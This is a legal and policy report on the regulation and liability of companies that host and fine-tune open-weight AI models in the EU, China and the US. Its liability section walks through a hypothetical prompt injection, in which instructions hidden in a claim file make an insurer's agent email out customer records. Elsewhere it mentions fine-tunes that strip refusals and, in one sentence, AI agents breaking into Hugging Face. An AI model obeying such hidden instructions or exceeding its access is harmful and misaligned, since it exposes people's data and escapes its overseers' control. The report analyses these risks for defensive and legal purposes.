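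The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Digital Omnibus, lists examples of such measures in its introductory recitals, including trained refusals, filters on prompts and output, abuse detection, and a way for people to report abuse. Providers that keep control of a system, for instance through a website, may also need to monitor and report misuse. For open-source releases, what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the developer distributes the system.

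This ban has no compute threshold. If someone spends a few dollars on fine-tuning to remove an open-weight image model's refusals, the fine-tune is far too small to make anyone the model's provider. But a managed service that offers the modified model could still violate the ban as the provider of the system. The ban matters much less to a service that only generates text, and it does not cover hacking or biological weapons.

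### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for model providers since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order changes, have a model withdrawn from the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use these powers if talks fail. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Because the Commission counts later versions from the same original training run as the same model, some newer releases may also get this extension.

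These powers mostly do not apply to hosts. National authorities generally supervise an AI system when its provider did not develop the underlying model, while the AI Office supervises it when one corporate group made both the system and the model. National authorities would therefore supervise Kimi on DeepInfra, but the AI Office would normally supervise Ergo on Amazon's Bedrock. A host that operates in several EU countries might have to deal with several regulators.

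The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or formal case over an open-weight model under the AI Act. The closest examples come from other laws. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, over sexual images made with Grok. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The order covered DeepSeek's own service, so it did not stop other companies from hosting the weights.

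The AI Office has had its powers for only four months, so the lack of cases is weak evidence of how strict it will be. It may also be short of staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### China regulates whoever offers the service

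China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 15, 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. They define a provider as any organization or individual that uses generative AI to offer a service, including through a programming interface. A Chinese equivalent of DeepInfra would therefore be a provider even if it ran another company's weights unchanged.

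Chinese law holds a provider responsible, as the producer, for the content its service generates. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and distributing it, correct the problem (for instance by further training), and report it. If it finds a customer using the service for illegal activity, it must warn the customer or restrict or end their access, keep records, and report the case to the authorities. European law has no comparable general duty for companies that host language models.

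Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A service built on another company's model can often use a simpler registration if the developer has already filed the model. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the full filing and 105 applications had completed the simpler registration. The standards committee TC260 also issued guidance telling companies to build public services only on filed models. It is less clear which procedure applies to a host that downloads and fine-tunes a filed model, since the fine-tuned model may no longer behave like the filed version.

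Other Chinese rules add identity checks and logs. A regulation on synthetic content, in force since January 2023, requires services to verify users' real identities, for example by phone number, before letting them publish. Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated content. If a user asks for content without a visible label, the service must record who received it and keep that record for at least six months.

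China assigns the duties to the company that can filter a prompt or suspend a customer. But Chinese providers must block political speech, among other content, so strict filtering under these rules does not necessarily protect well against hacking or biological weapons. CAISI found that one Chinese model was heavily censored in Chinese and that another readily helped write exploits, although a Chinese host may well add filters.

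The Interim Measures do not cover a company that runs a model only for its own staff, or a Chinese model that a foreign host serves abroad. Neither these rules nor the AI Act normally applies when DeepInfra sells K3.1 Pro to an American customer for use in the United States.

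## US rules on whom hosts may serve and which models they may run

No general US statute requires DeepInfra to verify the customer, filter prompts or keep logs when it sells Kimi K3.1 Pro to an American company. US rules restrict narrower activities, such as dealing with sanctioned customers, providing large amounts of computing to Chinese companies abroad, and using certain Chinese models in defense work. Congress and the Commerce Department have proposed much more than they have adopted.

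| Status | Measure | What it means for a host |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Sanctions and limits on helping foreign military intelligence | Refuse certain customers, whatever the model |
| In force since November 19, 2026 | Interim rule on overseas data centers | A license for chips that serve Chinese companies on a large scale |
| In force | Entity List | Limits on what a host may send to a listed developer; no ban on running its model |
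| In force | Defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 | No DeepSeek models in work for the Pentagon, with exceptions |
| In force | California's SB 53 | No duties for a host that trained nothing |
| In effect from January 1, 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | No duties for a host that trained nothing |
| Pending | Remote Access Security Act | Could bring rented computing under export control |
| Pending | Defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027 | Could restrict contractors that use Chinese models and their derivatives |
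| Pending | China FIREWALL Act, FRONTIER Act | None unless enacted |
| Voluntary | White House Accord of September 2026 | Commitments by the companies that signed |
| Abandoned | 2024 proposal to identify foreign cloud customers; AI Diffusion Rule | None |

### Customers a host must already refuse

US sanctions bar American companies from dealing with listed people and organizations, and from most business with countries such as Iran and North Korea. The sanctions apply to inference services as they do to banks, and a company can face a civil penalty even if it didn't know who its customer was. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Russia sanctions already cover some "cloud-based services".

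Export rules also prohibit American hosts from knowingly supporting military intelligence services in some countries, including China and Russia, without a license. This applies even if anyone can download the model for free. Neither set of rules requires an identity check, but a host that knows only a customer's email address and card number is unlikely to notice a violation.

### The abandoned plan to identify foreign customers

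In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies and resellers would have collected names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. The proposal would also have required the cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

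The proposal would have covered infrastructure providers but probably not most managed inference services. It applied to services on which a customer can run software "that is not predefined", as they can on a rented machine. A DeepInfra customer can only send prompts to a model that DeepInfra has chosen and loaded. The reporting duty concerned training, so using a finished model to write malware would not have triggered it.

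BIS never finalized the proposal. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that the reporting duty was based on. The identity checks were based on a separate order that he had signed in January 2021. He did not revoke that order in January 2025, so a later administration might be able to revive the checks without a new law.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Export law has traditionally covered things that leave the country, such as a shipped chip or a downloaded file. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 opinion in which BIS decided that cloud computing was not subject to its rules. BIS also took the view that a foreigner who uses software on an American server but cannot download it has not received an export.

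Chinese companies could therefore legally rent chips they were not allowed to buy. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives the example of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 B200s.

The Remote Access Security Act would redefine exports to include remote access. It would let BIS write a rule for hosts and punish companies that broke it, including those renting out chips inside the United States, but would not itself set such a rule. The House passed the bill 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). The Senate has not passed it, and the bill will lapse if the Senate does not vote on it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. An earlier version also stalled in the Senate.

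Supporters argue that banning the sale of a chip while allowing its rental makes no sense. Tan takes this seriously but lists several drawbacks. BIS already struggles to enforce its hardware rules, so cloud companies would do most of the checking. Some foreign data centers might buy Chinese chips to avoid the trouble. American intelligence agencies, which can legally collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud companies, might also learn less about what Chinese developers are doing.

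Tan suggests starting with strict checks on customers on the Entity List, a US list of companies that face special export restrictions, and auditing other customers once they pass a computing threshold. Because most customers of inference services use very little computing, this approach would suit those services fairly well but do almost nothing about misuse.

### The November 2026 interim rule

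On November 16, 2026, before the Senate had acted, BIS announced an interim rule that took effect three days later. The rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around chip restrictions, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

The rule still regulates chips rather than rental services. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a license to export advanced chips, or to transfer them abroad, if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. An owner who bought the chips lawfully also needs a license before starting to serve such companies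 above the "significant" threshold. Data centers that were already above it have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

Significant means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. To get a chip's score, one multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

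4,500 × 8 = 36,000

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips

| Use | B200s or similar chips | Total processing performance | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest setup for Amazon's Ergo | 8 | 288,000 | 2.4% |
| Cluster that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 | 64 | 2.3 million | 19% |
| Just above the threshold | 334 | 12.02 million | 100% |
| INF Tech in Indonesia | 2,300 | 83 million | 690% |
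| Tencent's deal in Japan | 15,000 | 540 million | 4,500% |

One Chinese company that rents a cluster to run Kimi K3 is well below the threshold, but the rule counts all customers from the listed countries together, along with data centers linked closely enough to work as one. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computers that serve customers from those countries separate from the rest.

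The rule requires data centers abroad to find out who their customers are and who owns them. *Trump administration moves to restrict China from indirect access to AI technology* (2026), an Associated Press story published by WDBO, reports that overseas data centers serving companies in the listed countries must identify their end users. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes text that calls for "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership. A customer registered in Singapore may have a parent company in Shenzhen, which a passport scan won't show, so the host needs company records. If the customer is a reseller, the host also needs records for the companies behind it.

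Chip buyers already had to do some of this. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance that applies the license requirements to a Chinese company wherever it operates. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows licenses to ship certain chips to China only if the recipient uses "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) checks to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. A Chinese host with such chips may therefore face stricter US requirements for checking customers than DeepInfra does in the United States.

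#### Whether the rule covers inference

The rule covers access to chips, regardless of which model runs on them. A European company can run Kimi on any number of B200s in a French data center without approaching the threshold, because neither the customer nor its parent is Chinese. Moonshot's nationality would matter only if the data center were computing for Moonshot, for instance by running Moonshot's service.

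It is less clear whether an overseas host that sells model outputs rather than access to machines is providing "compute". BIS wants to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models, and ordinary uses of a hosted model, such as having Kimi summarize contracts, don't train one. The rule also leaves in place at least part of BIS's older position on remotely used software. On the other hand, the rule's threshold measures processing performance and makes no exception for inference. The rule also covers computing provided "to or for" the listed companies, and an inference service plainly uses its chips for its customers.

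A large overseas inference service should probably assume that its chips count, and would then have to work out how many. Suppose it has 1,000 B200s that all serve every customer, and companies from the listed countries send a fifth of the requests. If BIS counts only those companies' share of the work, the total is 7.2 million, below the threshold. If it counts every chip that serves them, the total is 36 million, three times the threshold. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of adding up computing power to be key issues for companies to raise before comments close on January 19, 2027.

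The rule mostly does not cover hosts in the United States, because a chip that an American company buys and uses at home is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap. The overseas gap was probably larger. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that China could have remote access to computing equal to about a million of Nvidia's older H100 chips by the end of 2026. The estimate ranges from 680,000 to 1.46 million, and even the low end is around 900 times the threshold.

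### Why published weights are outside export control

US export rules generally do not apply to information or software that is already public. Under section 734.7, material counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. Kimi K3.1 Pro is on Hugging Face, so it very likely qualifies. Moonshot requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement, but this restricts their business rather than the copying of the model file.

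In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a control category for the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. *The Open-Weight Paradox* puts the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute and quotes an exemption for any model that had been "published". BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the category for weights.

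The rules differ for a host's private fine-tune of Kimi because the host has not published it. The fine-tune probably falls under the lightest level of control, since there is no special category for weights. The host could send it to a customer in Germany without a license, but would need one to send it to a customer in Iran or a company on the Entity List.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The models have since returned to the market.

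Harvard Law Review doubts that the directive was lawful. A user who sends a prompt gets an answer and never sees the weights or the code, and BIS has held that merely potential access to technology does not "release" it. The rules also do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as releasing its source code, even though people can reconstruct the code with difficulty. This comparison counts against a possible government reply that users can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers. The case against the directive is stronger for an open-weight host. If the weights themselves are outside the regulations because they are public, it is hard to see how letting someone query them could export the model.

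Harvard Law Review discusses a theory by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein that some of a model's outputs could themselves be controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop a controlled item. What Kimi writes for a customer in a private session isn't published, even though its weights are. If the theory is correct, a host whose copy of Kimi wrote a sophisticated hacking tool for a customer abroad might have exported that tool. BIS does not appear to have applied the theory to a host.

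### Chinese developers on the Entity List

Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI and the GLM models, is on the Entity List. American companies need a license to send it anything subject to US export rules, and BIS normally refuses. But the listing doesn't prohibit Americans from downloading what Zhipu has published, so a US host can run GLM-5.3, though it should be careful about sending the company unpublished code or other technical help.

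The list's restrictions might also cover a listed developer's subsidiaries. In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed companies, then suspended that change for a year. Its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) set the suspension to end on November 9, 2026 unless BIS extended it. A host that deals with an affiliate of a listed developer should check which version of the rule is in force before sending it anything.

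To stop Americans from running a Chinese model, the government would need a rule restricting its import or use. It could issue one under a 2019 executive order on information technology from foreign adversaries, which it used in January 2025 to restrict Chinese software and hardware in internet-connected cars. The Commerce Department does not appear to have adopted such a rule for AI models.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China want Congress to act before Chinese models become hard to replace. They compare the models to Huawei's network equipment. Small carriers kept buying that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The comparison works for companies that have built products around one model, but it is weaker for a company that reaches Kimi through an interface. Such a company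 may be able to switch to Ergo in an afternoon and spend the next few weeks testing the result. The committees also report that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its best models. That could deprive American hosts of future releases, though they would keep the copies they already have.

### What the defense bill could mean for contractors

The government has placed the strictest limits on its own suppliers. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 already requires the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems and bars contractors from using it in Pentagon work, with exceptions for purposes such as research.

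The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027 is not yet law. Congress was still negotiating it on November 19, according to EconoTimes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the version that the full House passed with the one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. Section 1651 of the Senate version defines derivative models, but a contractor cannot rely on that definition until both chambers agree on a text.

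Suppose a company that maintains aircraft for the Air Force has fine-tuned Moonshot's Kimi on its own repair manuals. It did the training in Ohio, on American chips, and has had no contact with Moonshot. If the final law restricts Chinese models and defines derivatives by the model they were built from, the company's version would still be restricted.

| What the contractor runs | Whether it contains Kimi's weights | Likely result under a test of ancestry |
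|---|---|---|
| Kimi, unchanged | Yes | Restricted |
| A compressed copy | Yes, rounded | Restricted |
| Kimi with the contractor's own adapter | Yes, with a small file of changes on top | Restricted |
| A full fine-tune | Yes, slightly altered | Restricted |
| An American model trained on Kimi's answers | No | Depends on whether the definition includes distillation |

Under a test of ancestry, the contractor's model would remain a derivative of Kimi however much further training it received. This is nearly the reverse of the EU's one-third test, under which a fine-tune almost never changes who the model's provider is.

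Distillation is the hardest case to write a rule for. A contractor can check whether a file contains Kimi's weights by comparing it with the original, but no comparison will reliably show that an American developer trained a model on some of Kimi's answers. If the definition includes distillation, contractors will have to rely on what their suppliers tell them.

Even ordinary fine-tunes can be hard to trace from the public record on Hugging Face. A contractor's programmers may also use a Chinese model inside a product they bought. The House committees requested documents from Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, in their investigation of how American companies use these models.

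A contractor would be wise to ask each software supplier which original model its product uses, record which model each of its own fine-tunes is based on, and run its defense work on separate systems. If the final restriction covers only work under the contract, as the DeepSeek ban does, the contractor could keep using Kimi for its airline customers. If it covers the whole company, the contractor would have to replace Kimi everywhere.

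The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), a separate House bill, imposes no obligations on contractors or hosts unless it becomes law. Like the Remote Access Security Act, it would have to be reintroduced in the next Congress if it isn't enacted in this one.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, is the main US law on the safety of frontier models. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they secure their unreleased weights. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state. But the law applies only to a "frontier developer", defined as someone who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds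 $500 million.

DeepInfra did not train K3.1 Pro, so running it creates no duties under SB 53, even if Moonshot used enough computing power for the model to qualify. The law has no category for companies that only deploy a model.

One small fine-tune of a model just above SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations does not seem to make a host a frontier developer. The law counts later fine-tuning toward a model's total, but its definition of a frontier developer requires that the developer itself has used, or intends to use, that much computing. A host would have to repeat a large fine-tune of 3 × 10^20 operations more than 300,000 times to reach the threshold.

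A company can be both a developer and a host. If Ergo's training exceeded the threshold, the law would give Amazon duties for that model, including explaining how it manages the model's risks. Amazon would have no such duties for the Kimi models it sells through Bedrock, although at least one has similar ability.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue test. The act applies to models that someone develops, deploys or operates in New York, but only developers have duties under it. The 2025 text also treated a company that acquired all the rights to a frontier model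 as its developer, but a host that downloads Kimi under Moonshot's license does not acquire all the rights to it.

### Federal preemption, the June order and the Accord

Congress can override state law but does not appear to have overridden either act. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for a federal law to replace them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remains in force unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it.

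The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on advanced AI, was still waiting for a committee vote in August 2026. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the vote held in September and, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, wanted the bill to include rules on containing AI. For hosts, the bill's definitions matter more than whether it replaces SB 53. If it covers only companies that train models, as the state laws do, replacing those laws would change very little for a host like DeepInfra.

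The June 2026 executive order does not create a general duty for hosts either. An executive order directs federal agencies, which can impose conditions through government contracts or use powers Congress has already given them. A host that sells to the government might therefore face new contract terms, while one that sells only to private companies would have no new obligations until an agency issued a binding rule. The White House shelved a separate draft order on hosts' liability.

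The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 29, 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed under it to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Amazon, Microsoft, DeepInfra, Fireworks and Together AI are not on that list. Google's cloud division supports Kimi K3, so Google's auditors could in principle examine how it hosts other companies' models. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and may specify whether auditors must do this.

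## Liability when a hosted or modified model causes harm

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 allow authorities to fine companies, but neither compensates people whom a model has harmed. Those people have to sue, mostly under laws that predate language models.

Suppose a developer in China publishes a model's weights. A fine-tuning service trains a copy on an insurer's old claims, each paired with the action a clerk took, which makes the model more likely to follow instructions in a claim file. A cloud company runs this copy as a managed service, and the insurer builds an agent on it. A criminal then submits a claim with instructions hidden in the text, and the agent emails him the records of 20,000 customers in Europe and the United States without anyone breaking into a server.

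| Company | How it contributed to the leak | What could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Published a model that sometimes obeys instructions hidden in documents | More training against hijacking; a clear warning |
| Fine-tuning service | Made the model obey them more often and did not test for this | A hijacking test before delivery |
| Cloud company | Ran the model without a filter for hidden instructions | Switching on such a filter by default |
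| Insurer | Gave the agent the whole customer database and let it email anyone | Access to one policy at a time; a list of permitted recipients |

### Negligence: who owed the customers a duty

To win a negligence case under common law, the customers must prove that a company owed them a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused them damage. Courts in other European legal systems ask similar questions.

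The insurer is the obvious defendant because it collected the records, but US states disagree about whether a company has a general duty to protect personal data. In 2018, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let employees sue the hospital group UPMC after thieves stole the data of about 62,000 current and former staff, because UPMC had collected the data and allegedly stored it without adequate security. A year later, Georgia's Supreme Court found no such general duty in a case where a state agency had accidentally emailed the details of 4,757 people to about 1,000 others.

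The cloud company has a contract with the insurer but not with the insurer's customers, and it may still be liable to them. After a hacker took the data of about 100 million Americans from Capital One's storage on AWS in 2019, a federal judge in Virginia let negligence claims proceed against Amazon as well as the bank. The case settled, so it is weak authority, but it is probably the closest precedent for a host.

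The fine-tuning service knew that the model would process insurance claims and could foresee who would be harmed if it behaved badly, while the developer had never heard of the insurer. A court would also need jurisdiction over the developer, which is in China, and the customers might then struggle to collect damages there.

### What counts as reasonable care

US judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, following a formula by the judge Learned Hand. A company is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

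B < P × L

Suppose a leak would cost the customers €2 million, and a €2,000 hijacking test would cut the yearly chance of one from 2% to 1%. The test would save an average of 0.01 × €2 million, or €20,000 a year, so skipping it was careless. Paying clerks €300,000 a year to approve every action the agent takes would save at most €40,000 a year, so the formula does not require it. Real cases rarely have such precise numbers, but the same reasoning is why a court would probably focus on cheap controls such as the list of permitted recipients.

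Published guidance, such as the deployment guide from NSA, CISA and their partners, can help define reasonable care even if it is not binding. An insurer that gave its agent unrestricted email access after CAISI published the results of its hijacking competition would have difficulty arguing that the leak was unforeseeable.

A company can respond that hardly anyone in its industry follows the guidance. US courts have treated industry practice as relevant but not decisive since 1932, when an appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm. The tugs lacked working radios, which would have brought a warning, although few tugs carried them at the time. Hosts of open-weight models could likewise be held liable for skipping a test that costs almost nothing, even if most other hosts skip it too.

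Guidance can also help the defendant. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, gives the original developer the main responsibility for safety evaluations and companies that adapt a model only a secondary one. The fine-tuning service could cite it in its defense. But it also points out that hosts running inference can monitor use much as application developers can, which weakens the cloud company's position. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change in training data, training methods or tool use. Their recommendation is written for developers, but a customer's lawyer would surely argue that it makes just as much sense for the company that last changed the model.

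Some states give security guidance legal weight indirectly. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defense against certain data breach claims if their security program reasonably follows a recognized framework, such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. No such framework yet deals specifically with hosting open-weight models.

### Whether the leak would have happened anyway

The customers must normally show that, more likely than not, the leak would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. This is easy to show against the insurer, because if the agent had had access to only one policy, the data of 19,999 customers would not have leaked.

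It is much harder against the fine-tuning service, because the original model also obeyed hidden instructions occasionally. Suppose experts run the criminal's claim file through both versions many times. The original leaks records in 2% of runs and the fine-tuned copy in 10%. The share of leaks due to fine-tuning is:

(10 − 2) ÷ 10 = 80%

This exceeds 50%, so the customers would probably succeed on this point. If the original rate were 6%, the share would be 40% and they would probably fail.

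Repeated attempts also weaken the case. If the criminal submitted 50 such claims, the original model would have had a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of leaking at least once, and the fine-tuned copy a 99.5% chance. Fine-tuning would then account for only about 36% of the risk. The outcome may therefore depend on how many attempts the logs show and whether anyone still has the exact copy of the model. If the host keeps no text and deletes old models, neither side may be able to prove its case.

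#### The criminal's part in it

The criminal is also liable, though he may be hard to find. His involvement doesn't necessarily excuse the companies. Under the usual American rule, a third party's crime does not break the chain of causation if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. The reason to limit an agent's access is that somebody may try to hijack it, so the insurer has a weak argument that a hijacking broke the chain. The developer has a better argument, because several other companies made decisions between the model's release and the crime.

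A host is also harder to hold liable when the criminal is its own customer. If a gang rents access to Kimi and writes ransomware that shuts down a hospital, the hospital has no relationship with the host, and US law rarely requires a company to control what others do. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously refused to hold social media companies liable for a terrorist attack merely because terrorists had used their ordinary services. The case concerned an antiterrorism statute, but a host could argue that the same reasoning applies. That argument would be much weaker if the host had seen an alert about the gang and ignored it.

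### What the customers lost

Some of the 20,000 customers may lose money to fraud, but most will only worry about it. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm alone does not entitle people to seek damages in federal court, so many of the American customers' claims could fail at this last step.

European customers have an easier route through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency that had exposed the data of millions of people. It held that fear of misuse can count as damage, that the organization responsible for the data must prove its security was appropriate, and that an attack by outsiders does not automatically excuse the organization. Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about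 €100 per person in a 2024 case over data collected from Facebook. At that rate, compensating all 20,000 customers would cost €2 million.

The insurer decides why and how the data are used, so it is the main defendant under the GDPR. The cloud company and the fine-tuning service process data on the insurer's behalf and are liable only if they broke their own GDPR duties or went beyond the insurer's instructions. The developer never handled the data, so it has no liability under the GDPR.

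### The EU's new product liability rules

Under product liability law, a manufacturer has to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends this rule to all software, for products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. The original date was December 9, but a correction in May 2026 changed it.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) will not help the insurer's customers much. It covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. Its recitals distinguish destroyed data from leaked data and rule out claims based only on a privacy infringement or a financial loss. A customer who develops a diagnosed anxiety disorder might have a claim, but everyone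 else has to rely on the GDPR or negligence law.

Suppose the hidden instructions instead caused the agent to delete files, and it wiped private photographs that customers had stored in the insurer's app. The directive would apply if nobody could restore the photographs for free.

The insurer is liable as the app's manufacturer because it developed the app and put its name on it. The cloud company may be liable too. The directive does not cover services as such, but it treats a digital service as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The app needs the hosted model to process claims. This reasoning seems less convincing for a company that only rents out machines, and the European Union expressly excludes internet access from this rule.

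It is uncertain whether published weights are a product under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive. Its recitals include AI systems in software, which is a product, but exclude information, including "the mere source code of software". A developer could argue that a file of numbers is also information. But the weights determine what the system does when it runs, and a component can be intangible.

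#### When fine-tuning makes someone a manufacturer

Under the directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it to use, becomes liable as its manufacturer. A modification is substantial if it meets the threshold set by product safety law. If that law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

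This test has no compute threshold. Fine-tuning a model on 1,600 examples could make the fine-tuning service a manufacturer if it made the model easier to hijack, even though it would use far less than one-third of the original training compute, the threshold in the AI Act guidelines.

But the definition fits open-weight models badly. A developer that publishes weights should expect people to fine-tune them, and its risk assessment may well discuss how this weakens safeguards. The change would then be foreseen and so, on a literal reading, not substantial. The test in the European Union's recitals is broader, since a change in the product's risk profile is enough, but a recital can't override an article.

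The other difficulty is deciding which modifications are within the manufacturer's control. The European Union's definition includes any modification the manufacturer "authorises or consents to", and open-weight licenses usually authorize modification. On a literal reading, the developer would stay liable for what strangers do to its model, while the fine-tuning service would not be liable as a modifier. That seems to defeat the rule's purpose, and a court would probably require consent to a particular modification. The fine-tuning service may be liable anyway as the maker of a defective component.

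If the service does count as a modifier, it can still defend itself by proving that the defect was in a part of the product that its modification did not affect. This defense works when a machine has been given a new motor and its original brake is defective, but nobody can identify a part of a model that full fine-tuning left unaffected.

#### Free models inside commercial products

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model on Hugging Face under an open license would normally qualify. A company might not, even if it charges nothing for the download, because a free release can be part of its business. Kimi K3 probably fails both this test and the AI Act's because of its license terms for large hosts.

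If the exclusion does apply, the company that builds the model into a commercial product is liable for the model's defects, according to the directive's recitals. The insurer in the example would have to compensate its customers for a flaw in the weights it got for free from the university, and it couldn't recover the money from the university under the directive.

A host that sells an unmodified model from outside the EU may be the model's importer, in which case it is liable alongside the foreign manufacturer. If it is only a distributor, an injured person can ask it to identify a responsible company in the EU or the distributor that supplied the model, and the host becomes liable if it can't do so within a month. A European host should therefore find out who represents a foreign developer in the EU before offering its model.

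#### Evidence, defenses and contracts

Courts can order a company to disclose evidence once the injured person has made a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes this if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. Those rules can include a legal duty to build in logging. A host that lawfully kept no text has not refused to disclose anything, but it may have little evidence to rebut a presumption.

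The criminal's role matters less in a defective-product claim than in a negligence case. A company's liability to the injured person does not shrink when a third party exploits a weakness in the product, and the company cannot limit that liability in its terms of service.

Manufacturers have a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. A well-hidden backdoor in a trillion-weight model may qualify, but EU countries may restrict this defense. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products. A host could therefore be liable in Finland, but not in Germany, for the same undetectable backdoor.

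People generally have three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the responsible company, and lose the right ten years after the product entered the market. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. Hosts may want to keep any approval and lineage records for their models at least that long.

#### Which countries are ready

EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and 12 with draft laws. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. The German parliament scheduled a vote for October 8 (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and adopted the law that month (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). As of December 4, the Austrian government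 had still not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

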